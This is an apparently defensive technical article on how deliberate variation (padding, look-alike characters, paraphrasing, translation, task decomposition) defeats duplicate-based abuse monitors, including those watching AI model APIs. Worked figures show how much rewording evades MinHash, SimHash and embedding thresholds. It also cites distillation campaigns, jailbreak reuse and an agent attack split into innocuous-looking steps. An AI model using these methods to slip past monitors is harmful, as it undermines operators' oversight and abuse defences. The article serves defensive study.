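# How Deliberate Variation Defeats Duplicate-Based Abuse Monitoring, and Which Signals Survive It

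## What duplicate-based monitoring is and why abusers vary their requests

Email providers, AI companies, government comment portals and other online services that accept text from strangers use software to try to detect people who misuse them. Much of this software looks for repetition. A duplicate-based monitor treats many identical or similar emails, language model prompts or comments on a proposed regulation as a sign of abuse. It can do this without determining what they are for. Ten thousand copies of one prompt from several hundred accounts are suspicious even when a single copy would pass as ordinary work.

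An abuser's obvious countermeasure is deliberate variation, which means changing each copy of an item so that a monitor does not recognise the copies as related. The results are near-duplicates, items that differ in details but do the same job. Some kinds of variation take an abuser almost no effort and others take a good deal, and many of the signals a defender can still use come from that difference.

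Abuse at scale tends to repeat itself, mainly because resending something that works is easier than writing something new. It takes work to write an email that people answer, or a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer wants to withhold. Many abusive goals also require many attempts. Few people buy from an unsolicited advertisement, so the sender has to reach a great many. Someone probing a model's safeguards fails most of the time, changes the prompt slightly and tries again. A campaign is all of one actor's activity in pursuit of one abusive goal, across any number of accounts. The defender wants to find the campaign, but the monitor receives individual items.

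### Four settings

The largest recent cases come from APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs send requests to an AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI developers. Their aim was distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete reasoning, which any customer might ask for. The abuse was recognizable because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability.

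Those figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account. A campaign against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used far fewer prompts per account. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026 that fitted one extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, which reveals almost nothing about a customer. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, and Johnson specifies 1 July, so the campaign lasted nearly four weeks. Defences have improved since the spring. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data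 harvested by around 90 to 99%.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, repeat on a smaller scale. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six people attacked successive versions of a monitor for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Those who relied on jailbreaks reused variants of the same attacks across sessions, even after switching IDs. Their tasks came from two fixed benchmarks, which may have encouraged some of the repetition, but they repeated themselves even though they could see the monitor's scores and groupings as they worked.

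AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, allow a different kind of variation. Brown and colleagues describe a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets around the world. A separate program split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic later reconstructed the campaign from evidence in separate sessions. Splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless is called decomposition. The requests need not resemble one another, which makes decomposition hard to detect for any monitor that counts copies.

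Mass submissions are the oldest and least clear-cut of the four settings. US agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes local officials inundated with seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that federal law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments, not their volume. Both used to read and answer such comments in federal jobs, and they worry that a high count can hide the few comments that would improve a rule. The count matters to the press, though, and until recently submitters could inflate it without sending copies. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that the federal comment form let a submitter claim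 to represent up to 999,999 people. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on one rule that had drawn just over 164,000. The government removed the question about how many people a submitter represented in September 2026.

### One prompt's way through a monitor

Monitors in all these settings do the same five things: they represent an item, compare it with others, group it, judge the group and respond. The data-analyst prompt can serve as an example.

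The monitor first converts the prompt into a form that is quick to compare. This may be a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, or an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Later steps cannot recover anything this representation leaves out. The monitor then scores the new prompt's similarity to stored items and treats two items as related if their score is above a set value, the similarity threshold. A busy service receives too many requests to compare each one with every earlier one, so Brown and colleagues keep one average point for each existing group and compare new requests with those points.

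If a prompt passes the similarity threshold for an existing cluster, a group of items the monitor has judged similar, it joins that cluster. Otherwise, the prompt starts a new cluster. The monitor then checks clusters for abuse. The simplest check raises an alarm when a cluster reaches a set number of copies. A more careful check involves reading a sample of the cluster, because several thousand data-analyst prompts could come from a distillation campaign or from people following one popular tutorial.

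The response may be a log entry, a refusal or a ban. As an example of a severe response, *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google system closed 50,000 clusters comprising 130,000 channels on a large video platform in six months. When Anthropic banned an account in the networks behind the distillation campaigns, a new one took its place, so a monitor that stores evidence by account loses that evidence with every ban.

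Variation can cause failures at any of these points. Rewording changes the representation, and enough of it pushes the score below the threshold. This splits one campaign into forty small clusters, none large enough to trigger the judge. A monitor may therefore miss the campaign even if its judge is excellent.

### State, recall and false alarms

A stateless monitor judges each request or conversation on its own, while a stateful monitor keeps earlier traffic and uses it to judge new requests. Every duplicate-based monitor is stateful, because counting copies requires a record of earlier ones. According to Brown and colleagues, AI companies usually put stateless safety monitors on their models, which score one conversation at a time and so can't detect misuse that shows only across many accounts.

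A monitor's performance is described by its recall, the share of abusive items or campaigns it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags. Both depend on what one counts. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, and they define the false positive rate as the fraction of benign conversations with a refusal. Recall measured this way is the same whether a campaign is stopped at its first step or its last, so they also report how many steps the attacker took before detection.

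Recall, the share of spam that a filter catches, is easy to overstate. Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, the home page of a long-running spam filter known as DCC, states that if 80% of all mail is spam and the filter finds that 70% of mail is spam, it detects 88% of spam. This calculation is correct only if everything the filter flagged was spam, but DCC detects bulk mail, and people subscribe to a lot of bulk mail.

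A third quantity, the base rate, is the share of all traffic that is abusive. One test by Brown and colleagues had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 benign ones. A false positive rate of 1% would therefore produce 272 false alarms, as many as there were harmful conversations.

Those false alarms would affect some legitimate users more than others, because some repeat themselves as much as any abuser. A company that answers customer questions with a language model wraps every question in the same long template. Software teams run automated tests that send identical prompts after each code change. Thirty students paste in the same assignment on the same evening, from accounts they opened that week, each with a slightly different request for help. The students look a lot like a small abuse campaign to a system that counts near-duplicates. The problem is at least as old as spam filtering.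 In *Detecting Bulk*, an essay on spam, Templeton recalls that the internet provider AOL discarded Harvard's acceptance letters to several AOL users because Harvard had mailed them all at once. John Levine of an anti-spam coalition told CBS News that technically there was "very little difference between e-mail you want and spam".

### Checksums and random text in email

Email providers were counting duplicate messages to catch spam, and spammers were varying their messages in response, two decades before AI companies faced the same problem. The providers' main tool was the checksum, a fingerprint computed from a message, which sites could share without revealing the message. O'Reilly's *Distributed Checksum Filtering*, a chapter in a handbook on spam, distinguishes two designs. Vipul's Razor and Pyzor exchanged checksums only of messages already identified as spam, while DCC, in production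 since the winter of 2000, exchanged checksums and counts for all mail. A mail server reported a message's checksum to DCC and received a count of the recipients who had been sent mail with the same checksum. If the count exceeded the server's own threshold, the server could log, discard or reject the message. DCC did not need messages to be identified as spam first, but its users generally had to keep a whitelist of the bulk mail they wanted.

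Robert J. Hall of AT&T described the countermeasure before DCC existed. His patent, *System and method for counteracting message filtering*, goes back to an application of December 1998. It describes dividing the address list and sending each part a different version of the message, so that filters that depend on duplicates fail. When The Register (2003) covered the patent, it reported that the commentator Dan Gillmor had wondered whether AT&T wanted it in order to sue spammers who used the method, but had rejected the idea because spammers were unlikely to be deterred.

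An ordinary checksum changes completely when a single character changes, so spammers evaded detection by having their software add a few random characters to every copy. In *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (2004), Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues concluded that a useful fingerprint should hardly change under any edit a machine can make automatically. They tested a fuzzy fingerprint, which gives similar codes for similar texts. It stood up well to random padding of up to two and a half times a message's original length, and it survived the replacement of up to a fifth of the text with synonyms. Swapping letters for look-alike characters defeated it only at around a fifth of the text, when the message was already hard to read and of little use to the spammer. Padding designed against this fingerprint was about twenty times as effective as random padding, so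 the researchers kept several kinds of fingerprint and chose among them at random.

DCC's operators had also moved to fuzzy checksums, and revised them several times as spam changed. Spam Resource's *What is Hashbusting?* (2010) calls adding random text a lost cause, since nearly every filter that compared messages could tolerate it. Legitimate senders had no reason to include such text, so by 2010 many providers treated it as evidence of intent to spam and suspended the sender.

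### What the goal holds fixed

Padding failed because it changed text that didn't affect the message's meaning. Templeton had already argued that two messages are the same if they mean the same to a human reader. His extreme case was a roomful of secretaries, each told to write a letter offering the same widgets at the same price. Computers of the time could not easily have matched those letters, but Templeton was not very worried, because hiring the secretaries cost too much for the trick to be common.

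A language model now does the secretaries' work for very little money. Mathur, Liu and colleagues observe in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, the full paper on the Google system, that generative AI gives functionally identical content a unique fingerprint every time, which defeats traditional matching. The 2004 synonym test changed no more than a fifth of the text because its designers thought further changes would alter the meaning, but a language model can now change more than that and keep the meaning.

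An abuser today can freely change the wording of requests, and can also change their order, their timing and the accounts that send them. The goal is harder to change. Templeton noted that an advertisement has to name its product and give the reader a way to respond, through a phone number, an address or a web page. A distillation campaign has to collect many answers about the capabilities its operators want to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours, whatever their prompts said. A stable signal is a feature of this kind, which an abuser cannot change without extra cost or loss of the goal.

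Some stable signals lie outside the text. *The Synthetic Gap*, another Google paper, describes abusers who posted videos too different to be clustered as repetitive content, but whose behaviour still followed similar patterns. In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic relied on shared payment methods, coordinated timing and the technical data attached to each request. Such findings provide linkage, which is evidence that different accounts or requests belong to the same actor. However, according to a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the companies behind the campaigns deliberately spread their operations over several providers, platforms and routes of access so that no single provider holds all the evidence.

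## Matching wording: hashes, shingles and similarity thresholds

Exact hashing takes the least computation of any way to recognise a repeated message. A hash function converts a text of any length into a code of fixed length, like the checksums in early spam filters. Identical texts always produce the same code, so a monitor can count copies of a prompt by keeping a table of how often each code appears. Exact hashing cannot match texts that differ even slightly, so adding a few random characters to each copy was enough to defeat it.

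Exact hashing still catches many copies, because many are identical. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* describes sorting 30 million web pages into groups of close copies. About 12.3 million pages landed in a group, 5.3 million of them in groups whose members were all identical. The other 7 million were in groups where at least some pages differed, and finding those groups takes a looser comparison. *FOLD* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data for language models, likewise describes how exact methods miss many documents that share most of their text but differ in some words.

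### What normalisation can undo

The simplest way to loosen exact matching is to normalise texts before comparing them, removing differences that the monitor's designers consider meaningless. Broder's version ignored punctuation, formatting and capitalisation. Two messages that differ only in these ways become the same string, so their hashes match.

*Finding Similar Items*, a chapter from a data-mining textbook, recommends replacing each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space. Deleting spaces altogether can create false matches. A sentence about a plane ready for "touch down" and one about a quarterback who scored a "touchdown" would then share a nine-letter string.

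Look-alike characters cause a similar problem. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same on screen but have different codes, so a program that reads codes treats them as different letters. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that in a related field, the detection of AI-written text, two established detectors missed 97.9% of the AI-written texts when look-alikes were swapped in. A table that maps each look-alike to its ordinary letter undoes the swap, and a filter can strip invisible characters in the same pass. It makes sense for the monitor to record what it removes, since invisible characters, like the random text in spam, can themselves be a sign of abuse.

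Normalisation can remove only some padding. It can cut a string of random characters or a known footer, but it has no rule for recognising a hundred words of sensible, irrelevant prose. The comparison method therefore has to work with that padding still in the text.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Broder compared texts by their shingles, which are short, overlapping runs of consecutive words (or characters) of a chosen length. The phrase "a rose is a rose is a rose" contains five four-word runs, but only three distinct four-word shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts, which Broder called resemblance, is the number of distinct shingles that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 when the two sets of shingles are the same and 0 when they have none in common.

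Take a message of 100 words and cut it into three-word shingles. One shingle starts at every word except the last two, which makes 98, assuming none repeats. Replacing a word in the middle destroys the three shingles that contain it and creates three new ones. If someone replaces k words, all well apart from one another, 98 − 3k of the original shingles survive and the two versions have 98 + 3k distinct shingles between them. The similarity is therefore

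(98 − 3k) / (98 + 3k)

Replacing five words lowers the similarity score to 0.73, and replacing ten lowers it to 0.53. Replacing twenty lowers it to 0.24, even though four fifths of the message is unchanged and a person would recognise it at once.

Similarity falls more when the changes are scattered. Replacing twenty consecutive words removes only 22 shingles, which leaves a similarity of 0.63. A new paragraph that changes a message's purpose can therefore reduce similarity less than scattered synonyms that preserve its meaning.

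The formula also makes the monitor look more effective than it is, because it compares an altered copy with the original. In a real campaign, the monitor may receive only altered copies. If two copies each have five words replaced, in different places, they share 68 of the 128 distinct shingles they contain. Their similarity is 0.53, the same as between the original and a copy with ten words replaced.

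*Finding Similar Items* advises making shingles long enough that any particular one is unlikely to appear in any particular document, since very short ones occur everywhere and make unrelated texts look alike. But Broder warned that longer shingles are more sensitive to edits, because one changed word affects as many shingles as there are words in each shingle. With the ten-word shingles used in the web experiment, changing five scattered words in the 100-word message would reduce its similarity to the original to 0.29.

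Spelling mistakes lower similarity less when shingles are made of characters rather than words. If the message is 600 characters long, five scattered single-letter errors leave a similarity of 0.89 with seven-character shingles, but 0.73 with three-word shingles, where a misspelt word counts as a new word.

Padding a message lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original. Adding 100 unrelated words keeps all 98 of the original shingles but roughly doubles the total, so the similarity falls to 0.49. Broder defined a second measure for this case, containment, which is the share of one text's shingles that also appear in the other. The original's containment in the padded copy is still 1, but the containment between two copies with different padding is about a half, because each lacks the other's padding.

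In *FindMyText*, Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) handle padded copies by looking at where the shared pieces lie. Their program records the position of each matching fingerprint in both texts and looks for chains of matches in which the shift between the two positions stays nearly constant. A long chain means a whole passage has survived, whatever surrounds it. They tested the program on edited fragments buried in unrelated text and measured how often a method ranked a true copy above a false one. The chain method did so 99.9% of the time on all three collections. MinHash, the standard method described next, did so between 28% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

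That test is hard on MinHash because the false copies were reordered and paraphrased versions of real documents, chosen to be similar without sharing a passage. MinHash often ranked them above the padded originals. An abuse monitor would usually want to catch the paraphrases too, but Olsen and colleagues say their method is not meant for extensively rewritten text.

### MinHash and banded lookup

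A set of shingles takes up more space than the text it came from, so large systems store a summary. MinHash reduces the set to a short list of numbers, called its signature. A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with a different hash function for each entry in the signature, perhaps a hundred times.

The share of entries on which two MinHash signatures agree is an estimate of the texts' Jaccard similarity. For each entry, every shingle that appears in either text is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when the shingle with that number belongs to both, and the chance of that is the number of shared shingles divided by the number that appear in either text, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 100 entries and a true similarity of 0.53, the estimate is typically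 off by about 0.05. MinHash tolerates the same changes as Jaccard similarity, give or take that error.

Comparing two signatures is quick, but a million documents make half a trillion pairs, and *Finding Similar Items* calculates that checking them all at a microsecond each would take almost six days. Banded lookup avoids most of these comparisons. It cuts each signature into b bands of r entries (the textbook calls them rows) and files the text under the contents of each band. Two texts become a candidate pair if their signatures match on every entry in at least one band.

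If the similarity of a pair is s, the chance that they agree on all r entries of a given band is s^r. They fail to match in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the lookup finds the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

This curve is S-shaped and steepest near s = (1/b)^(1/r), which is about 0.55 with 20 bands of 5 entries. The lookup almost never misses a pair well above this value. At a similarity of 0.8, for example, it misses about one in 3,000. Below 0.55, the chance of finding a pair falls quickly, and moderate variation is enough to bring the 100-word message into that range.

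The table also uses a setting of 14 bands of 8 entries from *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual training data.

| Words replaced in 100 | Jaccard similarity | Found with 20 bands of 5 | Found with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 99% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 58% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 2% | 0.02% |

After finding a candidate pair, the program normally checks the estimated similarity against a threshold. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* sets this at 0.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a new language model, sets it at 0.95 and acknowledges that the lookup misses some pairs that meet the threshold. (The two systems use shingles of five and seven characters, so their scores for this message would be somewhat higher than the table's.) These thresholds are sensible for removing duplicates from training data, where a wrong match discards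 a useful document, but a monitor that copied them would be tuned to catch people who make no effort to disguise their duplicates.

A campaign's size helps the defender a little. Even with a 2% chance per pair, a new copy with a similarity of 0.24 to each of a thousand earlier ones will, on average, form a candidate pair with about 16 of them. The lookup would find the campaign, but the check that follows would reject every pair unless the defender had set the threshold far lower than anyone cleaning training data would.

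### SimHash and Hamming distance

SimHash compresses a text even further, to a single code that is typically 64 bits long. It grew out of Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002), and Manku, Jain and Das Sarma adapted it for Google's web crawler in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (2007). The input is a list of features, usually words, each with a weight. The program hashes each feature to 64 bits and keeps 64 running totals, one for each bit position. Where a feature's hash has a 1, the program adds the feature's weight to the total for that position, and where it has a 0, the program subtracts the weight. At the end, positive totals become 1s in the code and the rest become 0s.

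Changing a few words shifts each total slightly, and most totals keep their sign. Similar texts therefore get similar codes, whereas an ordinary hash gives them unrelated ones. Hamming distance measures the difference between two codes by counting the positions at which they differ. Reordering the words doesn't change a SimHash built on single words, because the totals don't depend on word order.

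Charikar showed that a given bit matches in two texts' hashes with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the texts' lists of word weights. If five words change in a 100-word message whose words are all different and equally weighted, the angle is about 18 degrees. Each bit then has about a 10% chance of flipping, so roughly 6 of the 64 bits change. Replacing ten words flips about 9 bits, and replacing twenty flips about 13. Texts with no words in common differ in 32 bits on average.

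Manku and colleagues accepted a difference of up to 3 bits. In a collection of 8 billion web pages, precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) and recall were both near 0.75. This limit would work poorly for short messages. Under the same assumptions, the 100-word message with five changes would fall within 3 bits only about one time in ten, while the same five changes to a 1,000-word page would flip about 2 bits and usually stay within the limit. The limit also makes fast lookup possible. If a program cuts the code into four blocks of 16 bits, three flipped bits can change at most three blocks, so at least one block still matches exactly and can serve as the search key. Unlike banded MinHash, this search never misses a pair within the limit. A higher limit requires more blocks or shorter ones, and produces many more candidates to check.

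In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) compared MinHash and SimHash on about 400,000 pairs of texts in 41 languages. They altered up to a quarter of the characters, words, sentences and paragraphs in each text, then tested how often each method could match the altered text to its original. MinHash succeeded 54% of the time and SimHash 55%. Accuracy fell sharply for both when the changes included typing errors, and both did badly on short texts. MinHash used only ten hash functions in this test, which made its estimates coarse, so a larger signature might have done better. Still, API prompts and public comments are often short, and typing errors are about the easiest variation to introduce.

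### Lower thresholds and shared boilerplate

Lowering the threshold catches some altered copies, but it also risks matching unrelated messages. Much of the similarity between unrelated messages comes from boilerplate, the standard text that many senders include for innocent reasons.

Suppose two customers send 100-word prompts that begin with the same 60-word block of instructions from a popular guide and then ask about different things. They share 58 of 138 shingles, a similarity of 0.42. The two versions of the abusive message with twenty replaced words had a similarity of 0.24, so any threshold low enough to link them will also link the innocent pair. The banded lookup with 20 bands of 5 would find the innocent pair 23% of the time. Longer templates raise the similarity further. If a company puts a 200-word template around every 20-word customer question, its prompts will have a similarity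 of 0.83, higher than that of an abusive message with five words replaced.

Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, measured this effect on 1.6 billion pages. A person checked samples of the matches and found that 38% were correct for a shingle-based method and 50% for one based on Charikar's method. Most errors were between pages of the same website that shared boilerplate and differed only in the main item. Two online databases accounted for more than a quarter of the sampled shingle matches, and every pair from them that the evaluator checked was wrong.

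Henzinger's shingle method gave each page six codes and counted two pages as a match if at least two codes agreed. Pairs that agreed on exactly two codes were correct 24% of the time, and pairs that agreed on all six were correct 85% of the time. But her figures imply that about a third of all correct matches agreed on only two codes, so requiring three would have missed them.

Low thresholds cause another problem when a monitor builds clusters by joining every linked pair. A text can resemble two others that don't resemble each other. Broder notes that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. A few accidental links can therefore merge an abusive cluster with several innocent ones, and a reviewer who samples the merged cluster may find nothing wrong.

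The obvious remedy is to remove boilerplate before comparing. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997), in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, ignored any shingle that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, because nearly all of the most common shingles were machine-generated and made different pages look alike. An abuse monitor that copied this rule could delete the evidence of a campaign, because a prompt that arrives tens of thousands of times makes its own shingles common. To avoid this, the monitor would need to build its list of common shingles from older traffic or from already trusted accounts.

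Alternatively, a program can extract the main content of each document. *Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near Duplicate Detection* (2021) found that this raised recall on web pages, but that the extraction sometimes went wrong. For example, a program extracted different main content from identical documents.

Ordinary chatbot conversations also contain repeated text, because a program may resend everything said so far with each new turn. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Schelpe (2026) studied 5,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection and found that, with the history resent each time, removing exact repeats of earlier turns cut the volume of data by 80.34%. A monitor that compared whole requests would keep matching a long conversation with itself, so comparing only the newest turn works better.

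### Rewritten text

Having a language model rewrite a whole text lowers these scores far more than replacing a few words with synonyms. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, includes human texts rewritten by a language model. The Jaccard similarity between the vocabulary of the originals and the rewrites was 0.463, while a measure of their similarity in meaning was 0.886.

Single words survive rewriting better than shingles do. A vocabulary similarity of 0.463 means that, if the two versions use equally many different words, about 63% of each version's words also appear in the other. If words survived at random, only about a quarter of three-word runs would survive. The shingle similarity would then be about 0.15, and 20 bands of 5 would detect the pair roughly once in 800 attempts. Real rewrites keep some phrases whole, so the true chance is probably higher, but it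 would have to be many times higher for the method to be of much use.

Normalisation can't undo rewording. It works on case, spacing and look-alike characters because each has a standard form that a fixed rule can restore without knowing what the text means, but a paragraph has no standard wording. A monitor could replace every synonym with one chosen word, so that "purchase" always became "buy", but a rewrite also splits, merges and reorders sentences. Every added rule also makes more unrelated texts look the same.

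Paraphrasing can leave traces of the original wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, reports a test in which GPT-5.4 paraphrased sentences of 20 to 50 words with instructions to avoid direct plagiarism. Searching for exact phrases still identified the source document 65.5% of the time, and a search that also accepted similar words, insertions and deletions reached 84.3%. The test was easier than monitoring because every sentence had a source among 10,000 known documents and the program only had to pick the best match, while a monitor must also decide whether a new prompt is related to anything in its records. The improvement came from counting words with similar meanings as matches, and embeddings extend that principle from single words to whole texts.

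## Matching meaning: embeddings, retrieval and summaries

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred long. Its developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, to produce similar lists for both texts in a pair. Many of these pairs share few words, so the network has to learn what the words mean. A monitor that uses embeddings may therefore recognise two prompts as related even after a language model has completely rewritten one of them.

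The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The dot product A · B multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The length |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared numbers. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

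The table gives three advertisements an invented embedding of three numbers each. (Real embeddings are much longer, and usually nobody can say what any single number stands for.)

| Advertisement | Embedding | Share of words in common with the first | Cosine similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a cheap watch from our online shop. | (4, 1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Our web store sells inexpensive timepieces. | (3, 2, 2) | 0.08 | 0.95 |
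| Watch a cheap film from our online library. | (1, 4, 2) | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The cosine similarity between the first and second advertisements is (4×3 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (√21 × √17), or about 0.95. The second paraphrases the first but shares only the word "our" with it. The third shares six words with the first, including "watch", but sells something else, so a monitor that compared words would link the first advertisement to the third instead of the second.

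In practice, embeddings don't track meaning exactly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has the words "very well" added. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. A small word that reverses the meaning of a long text barely changes its embedding, so a request to write a scam email and a request to explain how to spot one could easily score as similar. *PTEB* (2025), which tests embedding models on freshly paraphrased text, suggests that some of their high benchmark scores also depend on shared wording, an advantage that paraphrasing removes. Scores fell more for short sentences because each word in them contributes more to the meaning.

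No cosine score cleanly separates paraphrases from other pairs of texts. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of how image models handle reworded instructions, used human-labelled pairs to find the best threshold for a recent embedding model. At that threshold, 0.825, only 67% of the accepted pairs were true paraphrases, and the reported scores imply that the model found about 85% of the true ones. The study used adversarial rewordings, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

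### Telling copying, rewording and translation apart

Translation defeats every method that compares words or letters. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram discussions for testing detectors, points out that language models can now translate each message in a campaign at no cost. Some embedding models can still match these messages, because their developers trained them to place a sentence and its translation close together.

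VIGINUM, the French government agency that looks for foreign interference online, built a method on this property. The method, described in *Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023), measures three distances between each pair of messages. The distance in meaning is the angle between their embeddings divided by 180 degrees. The distance in spelling is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one message into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The distance in language is 0 if the messages share a language and 1 otherwise.

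The program checks spelling first. If the spelling distance is below 0.31, it labels the pair as copying, which covers small changes such as an added hashtag or a swapped word. If the spelling differs more but the meaning is close, it labels the pair as rewording when the languages match and as translation when they differ. Any other pair counts as unrelated.

To test this, the researchers took 300 short texts: English tweets about disasters, French book reviews and news headlines. ChatGPT produced near-copies and rewordings of them, and the translation service DeepL produced translations. This gave 3,000 pairs of each kind. The researchers added 3,000 pairs of different texts from the same collections. The better of two embedding models separated pairs with the same meaning from the rest with 99.2% precision and 99.2% recall. The full method correctly labelled over 98% of the translated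 and unrelated pairs, and over 93% of the copied and reworded ones. Many of the errors were pairs that a person could reasonably have called either copies or rewordings.

This test was easy because its unrelated pairs were headlines drawn at random, which rarely report the same event. On a real platform, thousands of people write about one event on the same day. The best threshold in the test was a distance in meaning of 0.33, a cosine similarity of only about 0.51. For real tweets, Richard and colleagues tightened it to 0.2, a cosine similarity of about 0.81, to reduce false positives.

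The real tweets came from accounts that Twitter had removed in 2021 for amplifying Venezuelan government messages. After dropping retweets and very short posts, the researchers had 21,071 tweets from 239 accounts. They compared only tweets from different accounts, so repetition within a single account did not count. The method linked 2,159 tweets from 177 accounts through 9,381 cases of copying, 1,047 of rewording and 7,887 of translation.

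The linked accounts fell into two groups. One group of 17 copied and translated messages defending a businessman, Alex Saab. The other, of 152, copied and reworded advertisements for drinks, promotions for a television series and slogans for Mexican politicians. An earlier investigation had found the same two groups using hashtags and mentions, but the researchers chose their threshold partly because it recovered those groups. Twitter had removed every account in the data for manipulation, so the experiment doesn't provide a false positive rate for ordinary users. The agency has since released the method as an open-source library, VIGINUM's *D3lta*.

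Keeping the three distances separate preserves information that a single score would lose. A group of accounts that only translates messages may have different operators or software from a group that only rewords them. The method is slow because it compares all pairs of messages. A thousand messages make about 500,000 pairs, and computing the spelling distance alone took almost three minutes on one processor core. Another spelling measure performed about equally well but took seven and a half hours.

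### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, showed that paraphrasing sharply reduced the accuracy of several detectors that use only the text itself to identify AI writing. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written texts, the share of AI-generated texts that one well-known detector caught fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after another model reworded them. Watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, held up best, but its detection rate still fell from 100% to 57.2%.

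They proposed that the company running a model store everything the model generates. To check a suspect text, the company searches the store for the closest match and flags the text if the match is close enough. In the largest test, with 15 million stored outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrases when the store held passages modelled on books and 80.4% when it held passages modelled on Wikipedia articles.

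A larger store makes accidental matches more likely. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate fell by one percentage point for the books and by almost ten for Wikipedia. A popular service can pass 15 million outputs within days. The length of the suspect text mattered even more. In a store of 2 million outputs, the search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the text was only 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and it needed about 50 tokens to perform well.

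The best search method in these tests was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In one test with a store of 9,000 outputs from three models, BM25 caught 95.2% of heavily paraphrased texts, while an embedding method caught 75.4%. Names, numbers and technical terms tend to survive a rewrite, and a long passage contains many of them. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that retrieval performed quite well when machine-written passages were mixed into human text.

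Retrieval proved weaker against repeated rewriting. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that retrieval accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covered an early version of this result, asked whether the rewriting had destroyed the original meaning or the search had failed to recognise it. The ratings that Sadasivan and colleagues collected suggest that the search failure was mostly responsible. Depending on the rewriting model, people gave 70% or 83% of the rewritten passages a 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the content. The scores drifted down over successive rewrites, so some meaning was lost too.

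An abuse monitor could search past prompts in the same way, for example by comparing new prompts with those from a campaign it has already identified. This would be harder than in the experiment, where every paraphrase had a source in the store, because the first prompts of a new campaign have none. The store is also a liability because it holds everyone's conversations. Krishna and colleagues say that a false positive rate of 1% is probably too high in practice.

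### Comparing summaries

A company can also have a language model summarise each conversation and then compare the summaries. This comes close to giving the prompts the standard wording that normalisation can't restore. If the model reduces forty differently worded prompts to "asks for search keywords about kitchen flooring", the differences in padding, tone and sentence order mostly disappear, and the forty summaries have nearly identical embeddings.

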